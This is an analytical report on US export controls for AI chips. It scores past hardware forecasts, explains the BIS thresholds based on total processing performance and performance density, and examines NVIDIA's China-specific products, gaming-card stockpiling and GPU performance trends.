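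He also worried that companies would find it hard to correct a faulty model once it was "hard-wired" into a chip. This confused the chip's circuits with the model's weights. A TPU's arithmetic circuits are fixed, but the weights are stored in memory, and the chip's owner can replace them without changing the chip. Few manufacturers have built a model's weights into the circuits.

Batra, Jacobson and colleagues at the consulting firm McKinsey made predictions that are easier to score. In *Artificial-intelligence hardware* (2018), they estimated what hardware each of more than 150 uses of deep learning would need. GPUs then did almost all data-centre training, and the consultants expected ASICs to have about half of that market by 2025. For data-centre inference, they expected CPUs to fall from 75% to 50% and ASICs to reach 40%, leaving at most 10% for GPUs and FPGAs together.

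They were right that ASICs would grow, but overestimated how fast. GPUs still bring in roughly 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators, by the estimate cited earlier. That figure excludes chips that companies build for their own use and don't sell, but including them probably wouldn't make the forecast correct. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *AI Chips for Data Center and Cloud to Exceed $400 Billion* (2025) still described custom ASICs as an "emerging strategy" among the largest cloud companies, and made much the same arguments about cost and efficiency as were made in 2018. The inference forecast was worse, because large language models run too slowly on CPUs for most commercial services.

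Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Deep Learning Chipset Shipments to Increase to 2.9 Billion Units Annually* (2019) reported that small ASICs for devices were shipping but larger ones for businesses were behind schedule. The market researchers it quoted still expected sales to rise sharply in 2020.

The ASIC forecasts may yet prove right because of US export controls on China, a cause missing from all of them. Chinese buyers who can't rely on getting NVIDIA's chips have less reason to stay with GPUs. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* reports that Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba are all developing specialised designs, and that no Chinese GPU maker matches the leading ASIC companies in scale.

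Batra and colleagues' forecasts of market size were even less accurate. They expected sales of AI-related chips, including memory and storage, to reach about $67 billion in 2025. They divided AI processors into four markets, for training and inference in data centres and on devices, and put none above $10 billion. NVIDIA's data-centre business alone took in about $115 billion in the year to January 2025. Batra and colleagues also expected memory to grow more slowly than processors or storage, from $6.4 billion in 2017 to $12 billion in 2025. By most estimates, sales of HBM alone exceeded $12 billion in 2024.

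The consultants' method explains part of the error. They started from the uses of deep learning that existed in 2018, such as recognising faces, setting prices and driving cars. These did not include general-purpose chatbots, which would later make HBM scarce. The consultants did know about HBM, and they correctly reported that Google and NVIDIA were willing to pay three times the price of ordinary memory for it.

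### Products that were supposed to matter

Looking only at hardware that succeeded makes forecasting seem easier than it is. In the 2010s, well-informed people also had good reasons to expect a lot from several products that failed.

Intel's Xeon Phi was among the most promising candidates. It began as a graphics chip, but Intel gave up on selling it to consumers in 2009 and turned it into an accelerator for scientific computing. It had about 60 small cores when it came out in 2012 and up to 72 by 2016. The cores were related to those in ordinary PCs, so programmers could reuse much of their existing software. China's Tianhe-2, the world's fastest computer from 2013 to 2016, contained 48,000 Xeon Phis. In 2015 the US government refused Intel a licence to supply more for an upgrade.

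At that point a forecaster could reasonably have called Xeon Phi significant. Intel released a version for neural networks in December 2017, but it was much slower at matrix arithmetic than NVIDIA's V100. Intel began phasing out the main product line in 2018. Xeon Phi lacked the third of the four conditions for spillover, a separate mass market to pay for each new version, because Intel had abandoned the graphics card.

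FPGAs had strong supporters too. Microsoft put them in its data centres, and Intel paid $16.7 billion in 2015 for Altera, one of the two main manufacturers. FPGAs remain useful in telecoms and military equipment but never became a leading platform for AI. In 2025 Intel sold a majority of Altera in a deal that valued the whole company at $8.75 billion. SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put into it.

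Forecasters also named a memory technology that later failed. Batra and colleagues expected new kinds of non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, to earn more than $10 billion in 2025. Their best-known example was 3D XPoint, which Intel and Micron developed together. Micron abandoned it in 2021 and Intel in 2022.

It also seemed that CPUs might become important for AI again. In 2019 researchers at Rice University released SLIDE, a training program that skipped most of the arithmetic. Only a few of a network's units respond strongly to any one input. SLIDE found those units with hashing, a quick way of looking up similar items, and updated only their weights. On a large task with Amazon product data, a 44-core CPU trained the network 3.5 times as fast as a V100 GPU. The team later worked with Intel to raise this to seven times.

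If this method had worked for AI in general, controls on accelerators would have missed the hardware that mattered. But there were already good reasons to doubt that it would. It helps only when few units are active, and not every network is like that. Programmers also had to choose a hashing method to suit their data. Nobody had shown that it worked on very large systems, and the CPU computer was no cheaper than the GPU one. Other researchers were slow to adopt it, whereas the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had spread to almost every part of AI within about three years. The sceptics were right, but they had made the safer prediction, that the established hardware would stay ahead.

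### Which controls would work

Georgetown's CSET published several reports on AI chips in 2019 and 2020, covering which hardware would matter and what would happen if governments restricted it.

CSET correctly argued in April 2020 that leading AI work needed the latest AI chips and that CPUs were becoming less useful for it. Its estimate of the extra cost of using older AI chips is harder to judge because it depends on which generations are compared. Less efficient chips still have value, particularly during a shortage. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, found in 2026 that chip production is limiting the growth of AI computing and that sending even older AI chips to China leaves fewer for American companies.

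*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) examined the machines that make chips. The critical ones were for photolithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML was the only supplier of the most advanced type, which cost over $100 million each, and only ASML and Nikon of Japan sold the next best. Khan argued that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could preserve their technological lead by restricting both types together. He acknowledged that this could provoke retaliation and reduce the manufacturers' sales, since China provided 15% of ASML's revenue and 30% of the revenue of Applied Materials, the largest American equipment maker.

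Khan judged that China would very likely fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within a decade, a forecast that remains open until 2029. He also predicted that without imported equipment, Chinese factories would eventually be unable to make anything better than 90-nanometre chips, a technology from about 2004. Nobody can check this second prediction, because Chinese factories were never cut off from imported equipment. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their controls in 2023, but the factories kept the machines they had, bought many more, and used them to make 7-nanometre chips.

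In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) was mainly concerned with timing. He wanted governments to control chipmaking equipment first, because restricting only chips would lead China to invest in making its own. He cited Sunway TaihuLight as a precedent. It became the world's fastest computer using Chinese processors, after the United States had stopped Intel from supplying Xeon chips for Chinese supercomputers.

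The example is weaker than Flynn suggested. The refusal was in 2015, not 2016, and the chips were for Tianhe-2. TaihuLight topped the world ranking in June 2016, little more than a year later. A new processor takes two to three years to develop, so the designers of TaihuLight's processor must have started before the refusal, and an earlier Chinese supercomputer had used the same family of processors in 2011. Tianhe-2 supports Flynn's argument better, because its operators replaced the Xeon Phi chips with a Chinese accelerator in the upgrade that Intel was not allowed to supply.

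Flynn's forecast has held up well. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts NVIDIA's share of China's AI computing at 90% before the controls. By 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Geopolitical Tensions Fuel a Wave of AI Chip Independence*, the research firm TrendForce expected imported chips to fall from 63% to about 42% of the Chinese AI server market in a single year, and Chinese suppliers to reach 40%. Chinese government support for domestic chips, which was already growing before 2022, explains some of this shift. Epoch AI also found that China's own chips had many defects and were spread over too many companies to train the largest models, and that equipment controls made it harder to produce more. This fits Flynn's view that the equipment matters more in the long run.

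| Source | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang | Training stays in a few large data centres | Right |
| Hwang | Inference moves onto devices | Partly right |
| Batra and colleagues | ASICs take half of data-centre training by 2025 | Right direction, too fast |
| Batra and colleagues | AI-related chips earn $67 billion in 2025 | Far too low |
| Batra and colleagues | New non-volatile memory earns over $10 billion in 2025 | Wrong |
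| CSET | CPUs become less useful for advanced AI | Right |
| Khan | China fails to build competitive photolithography within a decade | Open until 2029 |
| Flynn | Chip controls lead China to make its own | Right |

CSET's choice of targets looks very good in hindsight, since the October 2022 controls covered both AI chips and the equipment to make them. But the controls were not an independent test of CSET's foresight, because Khan later worked at the White House National Security Council, and a recommendation looks like an accurate forecast when officials act on it.

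### Measuring the accuracy of technology forecasts

Eight forecasts are too few to give a success rate. The results of larger studies vary enormously, mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as a success.

A 2013 study by Fye, Mullins and two colleagues is among the strictest studies of forecast accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports its results. Each forecast gave a year for some event, and it succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after that year. A forecast made in 2018 for 2028 would succeed if the event came between 2025 and 2031. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. The five- and ten-year periods in the 2018 law fall within the shorter range, where most forecasts still failed.

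This rule can be harsh on forecasts that look only a few years ahead. In September 2005, Livermore predicted that the first trillion-operation graphics chip would arrive in 2007, but it arrived in June 2008. The forecast fails if "2007" is taken to mean the middle of the year and just passes if it is taken to mean the end.

Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, used a much more generous standard. They took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 that five writers, one of them a novelist, had made in the 1990s. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 judgements of these predictions, scoring each from 0 (entirely wrong) to 1 (entirely right). A prediction counted as right if someone, anywhere in the world, had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use. The average score was 0.76.

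Predictions about sensors, communications and other information technology scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Kott and Perconti found the difference statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0044 if half-right predictions count as successes and 0.035 if they do not. They cite a similar result from Albright (2002), who checked predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in computing that forecasters could already follow in 1967.

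| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events with a date | Up to 10 | Within 30% of the period | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events with a date | 11 or more | Within 30% of the period | 14% |
| Albright | Computers and communications | 33 | Reviewer's judgement | About 80% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology | 20–30 | A working system exists | 0.76 average |

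The higher scores do not show that military forecasters are better than others. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements and removed qualifications such as "if research succeeds". They also settled disagreements between assessors by choosing the prevailing view, giving more weight to the assessors they considered most expert. Most importantly, they did not count technologies that the 1990s forecasts failed to predict, which they call a serious limitation.

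### Extrapolating a trend

Statistical forecasts avoid some of these problems because nobody has to judge whether they came true. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the past costs of 66 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, beer and nuclear power, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each past year, they predicted later costs using only the preceding five yearly changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

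In their model, a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year moves the whole future path. Measured in natural logarithms of cost, the expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past changes that the forecaster uses, and τ is the number of years ahead. The first τ comes from shocks adding up. The τ²/m comes from estimating the trend from limited data, and it grows faster, so a slightly wrong trend does most of the damage in long forecasts.

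For DRAM, the data give an average fall in cost of 36% a year and a K of 0.38. With 20 past changes, a forecast five years ahead has a typical error of

√(0.38² × 19/17 × (5 + 25/20)) ≈ 1.0,

which means that the actual cost may easily be 2.7 times higher or lower than predicted. That sounds hopeless, but DRAM's cost falls by a factor of 2.7 in only about two years. Someone who wants to know when a chip will reach a certain price would therefore typically be wrong by about two years. Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows for bad years that tend to follow one another, which makes the errors somewhat larger.

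Technologies that improve faster have larger random shocks, so their future costs are less certain. The size of these shocks, K, rises by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement on the logarithmic scale. But a faster trend also makes up for an error sooner, so the date when a fast-moving technology reaches a threshold should be no harder to predict. For computing hardware, a two-year error in a five-year forecast is much smaller than the roughly six years a forecaster could lose by expecting officials to limit arithmetic speed when they instead limit memory bandwidth.

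More data about production would probably not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that experience curves, which predict cost from the total number of units ever made, were only slightly more accurate than simple trends over time, and that the two methods usually erred in the same direction. Experts may do worse than either method. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

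Their test uses some hindsight. They dropped 13 technologies because the complete data showed no clear improvement, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

### From better technology to new uses

These results apply only partly to the problem Congress set in 2018. A trend can show when a known chip will reach a given speed or price, but not that people will use it for something else. In 2004, a forecaster could have plotted the speed of graphics cards per dollar and extended the line quite accurately to 2012, but the chart would not have shown that the cards would be used for neural networks.

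Once someone has suggested a new use for a chip, a researcher can use trends to estimate when it will become affordable, by working out how many operations it needs and what they cost today, then extrapolating. Trends don't reveal the new use itself, which has to be found another way, such as by comparing the mathematics of the task with what the chip can do. The estimate covers only cost, and software or a competing product can still decide the outcome.

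Expert forecasts that score well may be no better at naming important hardware in advance. By Kott and Perconti's standard, predictions of Xeon Phi, 3D XPoint and Graphcore's chips would all have been correct, because companies built and sold them, but for export control they would have been false alarms. A forecaster could also be right about all 81 technologies on a list that left out the most important one.

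None of these studies measured how often people correctly predict new uses for existing hardware. Measuring this would require a large set of dated predictions that each name a chip and a use, including predictions that proved wrong. The 2018 BIS notice is one of the few official lists that come close, but it has only six entries on computing, with no dates or performance limits.

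## Performance thresholds for AI chips, 2022–2024

BIS set its first limit for AI chips on 7 October 2022, almost four years after naming "AI chipsets" as a candidate for control. Exporters would need a licence to send the fastest chips to China. The new limit applied to individual chips. Earlier American limits had applied to whole computers, and BIS kept the existing computer limit, which was still measured by adjusted peak performance (APP).

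### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for a chip only if it met two tests. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at a total of at least 600 GB/s, not counting working memory. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, also had to reach 4,800. A chip could reach that with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

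Gupta and Reddie (2023) pointed out in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* that these limits almost exactly match NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020. Its links carry 600 GB/s and its arithmetic rating is 4,992. They also wrote that meeting any one of the tests was enough for a chip to be restricted. That cannot be right, because NVIDIA could still export the A800, one of their own examples, although its arithmetic rating is above 4,800.

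BIS took its thresholds from a chip already widely known to be important, but it applied them to many types of hardware, so it did not have to predict which design would succeed. The rule lists GPUs, Google's TPUs and several other kinds of chip, and sets out how to count operations in circuits that compute with analogue signals, light or short pulses. A fast enough neuromorphic chip, a type missing from the 2018 notice, would have needed a licence.

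### Total processing performance

In 2022 BIS counted almost every kind of operation, including bit shifts and simple logical operations. Read literally, the rule gave each chip in the Antminer S9 Bitcoin-mining machine a rating above 9,000 (about 286 trillion operations a second × 32 bits), nearly twice the limit. The chip fell outside the rule only because it lacked fast links. Exporters also complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an operation.

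BIS fixed this in October 2023 with total processing performance (TPP). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it considered writing a practitioner's guide to the old calculation, but decided to simplify the calculation instead. TPP counts only multiply-and-add steps, which make up nearly all of a matrix multiplication:

TPP = 2 × M × b

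M is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers. The 2 is there because each step contains one multiplication and one addition. The H100 performs about 494.5 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

Without b, a chip would seem faster whenever it used shorter numbers. The A100 performs 156 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and all three give a TPP of 4,992. NVIDIA has advertised a 1,000-fold gain in speed between 2016 and 2024, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that it compared 16-bit speed with 4-bit speed. The 4-bit figure also assumed sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros that doubles a chip's advertised speed. BIS does not count that doubling. Measured in TPP, the gain was about 130-fold.

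If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts. NVIDIA's specifications give these ratings:

| Chip | Trillion operations/s × bits | TPP | Links, GB/s | Licence for China under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 400 | No |
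| RTX 4090 | 660.6 × 8 | 5,285 | 64 | No |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 900 | No |

### The A800 and H800

NVIDIA had a substitute for the A100 within about a month. The A800 used the same chip at the same arithmetic speed, but its links ran at 400 GB/s instead of 600. The H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. It was also much slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. The rule restricted only chips that met both the TPP and link-speed thresholds, so NVIDIA could sell the H800 to China without a licence, although its TPP was more than three times the limit.

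Slower links hamper training because chips that share a large model constantly exchange data. But programmers can rearrange the work so that chips exchange less data or keep calculating during the exchange. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did this with a few thousand H800s, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

Gupta and Reddie also objected that the link test could miss the largest chip in the world. The start-up Cerebras makes this processor from an entire silicon wafer, with hundreds of thousands of cores that exchange enormous amounts of data. The test was based on the assumption that a powerful AI system consists of many chips, and it did not count data exchanged within a single chip.

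The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link test in October 2023, citing public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of the rule. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 now met the standard for control regardless of link speed, so the rule covered both the A800 and the H800. BIS said in one reply to commenters that it had kept the test, but this is evidently a mistake, as the revised entry contains no such limit.

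### Performance density

Manufacturers could easily have avoided a limit on TPP alone by selling several small chips in place of one large one. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives this as the reason for the second new measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon made with modern transistors, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older ones.

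The H100 has an area of 814 mm² and a density of 19.4. If NVIDIA cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. The 2023 rule requires a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all four would need one. Cutting the design into ten would avoid the requirement, because each chip would have a TPP of 1,582, but the buyer would have to connect all ten to match the speed of one H100.

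BIS also created a lower band because it found that chips below the 2022 limit were still useful for training AI with military applications, as Export Compliance Daily reported. Exporters of chips in this band can use a procedure called Notified Advanced Computing. They notify BIS before shipping to China, and BIS can still require a full licence.

| TPP and performance density | Data-centre chips | Other chips |
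|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Notification |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, density of 5.92 or more | Licence | Nothing, if TPP is below 4,800 |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800, density of 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification | Nothing |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification | Nothing, if TPP is below 4,800 |

NVIDIA designed its next Chinese products around these numbers.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | How it avoids the rule |
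|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP just below 2,400, density below 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density just below 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP just below 1,600 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | TPP just below 4,800, sold as a gaming card |

The H20 is as large as an H100 but about 85% slower at arithmetic. This is the intended effect of the density limit. A Chinese company needs 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, and each uses a full-sized piece of advanced silicon. But BIS no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so the H20 kept the H100's full 900 GB/s. The 2023 rule also did not limit memory, and the H20's was faster than the H100's.

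*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that the H20 shows hardware thresholds to be futile. Its example is Hunyuan-Large, then one of the largest openly available language models, which the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 and, according to its documentation, trained on H20s. The paper understates the threshold's effect by putting the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, when by TPP it is 15%. The threshold did not prevent Tencent from training the model, but it made training slower and more expensive. Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion weights for each token, and Tencent trained it on about 7 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per weight and token, training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips reached 40% of their peak speed, this would take 10,000 H20s about six weeks and 10,000 H100s less than one week.

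Epoch AI estimates that China legally received about a million NVIDIA GPUs in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. Most were presumably H20s, because the H800 had needed a licence since late 2023.

### Server CPUs

BIS's 2022 performance limits applied to any chip, including CPUs, and the rule listed chip types only as examples. The list left out CPUs, although a separate entry for slower chips in the same rule included them. CSET infers from the omission that BIS did not mean to control CPUs, or did not expect any to reach the limits for years, but a CPU that reached them would still have been covered.

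Meanwhile, CPU designers were adding matrix units, circuits like the Tensor Cores in GPUs. Using a separate accelerator makes software harder to write, and sending it data from the CPU takes time, which matters when a user is waiting for an answer. CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products and found four CPUs that seemed to need a full licence for export to China and 13 of Intel's Xeon server CPUs that seemed to need notification.

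The four chips are weak evidence that BIS had caught ordinary processors. Three were versions of the Prodigy, which the start-up Tachyum had announced but not delivered. The fourth was Tesla's D1, designed specifically for training neural networks. The Xeons matter more, because companies buy them in large numbers for general use. The cloud company Alibaba was advertising them as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and Naver in South Korea had begun replacing NVIDIA GPUs with them for some applications.

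Manufacturers rarely publish the figures needed to rate a CPU, so CSET multiplied the operations each core can do per clock tick by the number of cores and the clock speed. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, and the matrix unit in each core performs 2,048 operations per tick on 8-bit numbers. With all cores boosted to 2.9 GHz, its TPP is

2,048 × 64 × 2.9 billion × 8 ÷ 1 trillion ≈ 3,040.

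The processor has about 1,526 mm² of silicon. At its boosted speed, it has a density of 2.0, which puts it in the notification band. At its base speed of 1.9 GHz, its TPP is about 1,990 and its density is 1.3, so the exporter does not have to notify BIS. CSET used the boosted speed where it could find one, but noted that BIS had not said which speed was correct.

Intel could easily get under the limit by disabling the matrix units, which would cut the TPP to about 380. CSET expected American companies to do this, but also expected Chinese buyers to start switching to domestic CPUs for fear of further controls. China provided 27% of Intel's revenue in 2023. On the other hand, exempting CPUs would give China more chips for running AI models and free its scarce accelerators for training.

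CPUs also weakened one of BIS's checks on manufacturers, which requires chip factories to look more closely at any design with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and over 50 billion transistors. Very few CPUs use HBM, so a Chinese company could order a powerful CPU without triggering the check.

### Gaming cards

The RTX 4090, NVIDIA's best gaming card, went on sale on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS announced its first AI chip rule. Its TPP of 5,285 was higher than the A100's, but it had no fast links to other chips, so exporters could sell it in China without a licence.

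After BIS dropped the link test, it separated gaming chips from data-centre chips by whether the manufacturer had "designed or marketed" them for data centres. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that, on this basis, gaming cards below 4,800 TPP need no licence and those above it qualify for notification. NVIDIA avoided the notification requirement by releasing the slightly slower RTX 4090D for China.

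This test depends on the use a company intends and advertises for a product, so products with the same chip can face different limits. The L20 and the RTX 4090D both use NVIDIA's AD102 chip. NVIDIA had to limit the L20's TPP to 1,912 because it is a data-centre product, but could sell the RTX 4090D, a gaming product, with almost two and a half times as much.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, studied how far China could exploit this. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* (2024) found that a high-end gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and gave three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. Such cards have less memory bandwidth, fit poorly in servers, and come with a software licence that forbids most data-centre use. IAPS judged that good engineers could deal with these problems.

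NVIDIA's software also stops gaming cards from exchanging data directly, which slows training. In 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp. released modified software that removed this restriction from the RTX 4090, according to Gupta and colleagues.

### Three stockpiling scenarios

IAPS simulated a Chinese effort to collect as many high-end gaming cards as possible by 2035, under three sets of assumptions.

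| Scenario | How China gets the cards | IAPS's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Buys legally, but few enough to avoid provoking stricter controls | Likely if China struggles to make its own chips and US policy stays much the same |
| Massive investment | Buys legally on a huge scale and keeps broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would react; an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Has less access to legal sales and also relies on smuggling | Possible with better rules and checks |

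By stockpiling gaming cards, China could build a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of them over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. IAPS expected data-centre GPUs to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. China could still use the stockpile to quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but not to keep up with the best new models. The stockpile would probably provide at most a fifth as much computing power as the AI chips China would make itself.

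A million RTX 4090s can do arithmetic about as fast as 334,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the computing power available to China in 2026 at 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. A million cards would add about an eighth, which is useful but would not change China's position much.

IAPS expected demand for gaming cards to depend mainly on China's own chips, which it predicted would be about as fast as a high-end gaming card. The speed estimate was close, since Epoch AI rates Huawei's best chip of 2026 at roughly half an H100, and an RTX 4090 is about a third of one by TPP. But Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA this year, so Chinese companies still have a strong reason to look for other hardware.

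Many of the alternatives that Chinese buyers found were better than gaming cards. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, equals about twice the computing power of a million RTX 4090s. IAPS had named smuggling and foreign cloud services as possible alternatives, and the two seem to have made a ten-year stockpile of gaming cards largely unnecessary.

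By 2024 Chinese workshops were rebuilding RTX 4090 graphics cards for servers. They moved the chip onto a new circuit board, doubled the memory from 24 to 48 GB and fitted a narrower cooler so that several cards would fit side by side. The result was, in effect, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA had neither designed nor marketed as one. The "designed or marketed" test cannot account for this conversion, because it happens after export.

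The gap in speed between gaming and data-centre GPUs grew much faster than IAPS expected. NVIDIA's top gaming card of 2025, the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 6,700. The best data-centre GPU of that year, the B300, reaches 36,000 on 8-bit numbers, already more than five times as much. IAPS forecast training speed, so the comparison is not exact. Gaming cards are therefore becoming less attractive for large models without any change in the rules.

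The US and Chinese governments both added further limits. NVIDIA made an RTX 5090D for China with a TPP of about 4,750, then released a second version in August 2025 with a quarter less memory and memory bandwidth, presumably because US officials had begun to limit memory that year. The think tank IFP reported in 2025 that Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, a professional card related to the RTX 5090, apparently to help domestic manufacturers. This differs from the scenario IAPS had considered when it asked how many cards China could get if it wanted as many as possible.

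### Progress in 102 NVIDIA GPUs

How quickly chips exceed a fixed limit depends on which property the limit applies to. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated the doubling times for arithmetic and memory from the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to each property, which assumes that the property grows by a constant percentage every year.

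| Property | Growth per year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62.3% | 1.43 |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 51.4% | 1.67 |
| 64-bit arithmetic | 20.1–40.1% | 2.05–3.79 |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 |
| Price at release | 14.8% | 5.03 |
| Power consumption | 4.6% | 15 |

A GPU's rate for 64-bit arithmetic depends on how many 64-bit circuits it has, and in NVIDIA's best AI chips that rate has fallen. The B300, its best AI chip of 2025, performs about 1.25 trillion 64-bit operations a second, about a fiftieth of the 67 trillion performed by the H100 of 2022. Because APP, the 2006 measure, counts 64-bit arithmetic, a forecaster who still relied on it would have concluded that NVIDIA's AI chips were becoming less dangerous.

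These are peak speeds from NVIDIA's documents, which real programs seldom reach. For GPUs made before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits, Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit speed. They lacked reliable prices for about a third of the GPUs. They doubt the trends will continue, because much of the recent gain came from using shorter numbers and joining two chips into one, and neither can go on indefinitely.

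To estimate the performance gap, they compared the best GPU in the United States with the best that NVIDIA could export to China. The B300 performs 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 56,000. Under the 2022 rule the best exportable chip would still be the H800:

56,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 3.54

Under the limits of 2023, which BIS kept in its rule of January 2025, it is the H20:

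56,000 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 23.6

In December 2025 the US government agreed to let NVIDIA sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and the gap fell back to 3.54. Del Sozzo and colleagues remark on this return to the same figure, which occurred because the H200 and the H800 have the same arithmetic speed. Per dollar, the gap was 5.16 with the H20 and 2.57 with the H200.

The B300's unusual speed on 4-bit numbers makes all of these gaps look larger. Halving the bit length normally doubles a chip's speed and leaves its TPP unchanged, but the B300 is about 3.1 times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers. For a customer who needs 8-bit numbers, the gap is a factor of about 2.3 with the H800 or H200 and about 15 with the H20. The gaps also leave out memory, smuggling, rented computing and China's own chips, so they measure what the rules allow NVIDIA to sell rather than how far behind Chinese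 AI is.

### How fast a fixed threshold ages

Suppose officials set a limit at the speed of today's best chip. If speed doubles every T years, then after t years the best chip will exceed the limit by a factor of

2^(t/T).

With the doubling times for 16-bit arithmetic and memory bandwidth, this gives:

| Years since the limit was set | Best chip ÷ limit, arithmetic | Best chip ÷ limit, memory bandwidth |
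|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 127 | 7.6 |

The limit of 4,800 is a good test because it was just below the TPP of the A100 (4,992), the best chip of 2020. Five years of growth at this rate would raise the A100's TPP to about 56,000, which matches the B300's. The match is partly luck, because with 8-bit numbers the B300 is only 7.2 times as fast as the A100, a doubling time of about 1.75 years. The limit was two years out of date when BIS introduced it, since NVIDIA had already announced the H100.

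In the 1990s, growth like this was a reason to raise the export limits on computers every year or so. BIS has not raised the 4,800 limit, and it has less reason to because the limits now serve a different purpose. In 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit widens that lead as American chips improve, provided that China cannot get or make better chips some other way.

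Performance thresholds are difficult to use because ordinary products also get faster. A type of chip reaches a threshold in T × log₂(threshold ÷ current speed), where T is the time its speed takes to double. A type at a quarter of the threshold therefore needs two doublings, which take 2.9 years at the pace of data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA's best gaming card had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,560 in early 2022 and 5,285 that October. CSET had expected more CPUs to reach the threshold too. By CSET's method, the 128-core Xeon that Intel released in September 2024 has a TPP of about 6,700, which is high enough to need a full licence.

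Gupta and Reddie proposed updating the thresholds every two years and reconsidering what they measure every five years. If the 16-bit trend continued, the best chip would become 2.6 times as fast between updates, which is tolerable. But five years is a long time to keep the wrong measure. BIS removed its link test after one year, and by then NVIDIA had designed and sold two chips to get around it.

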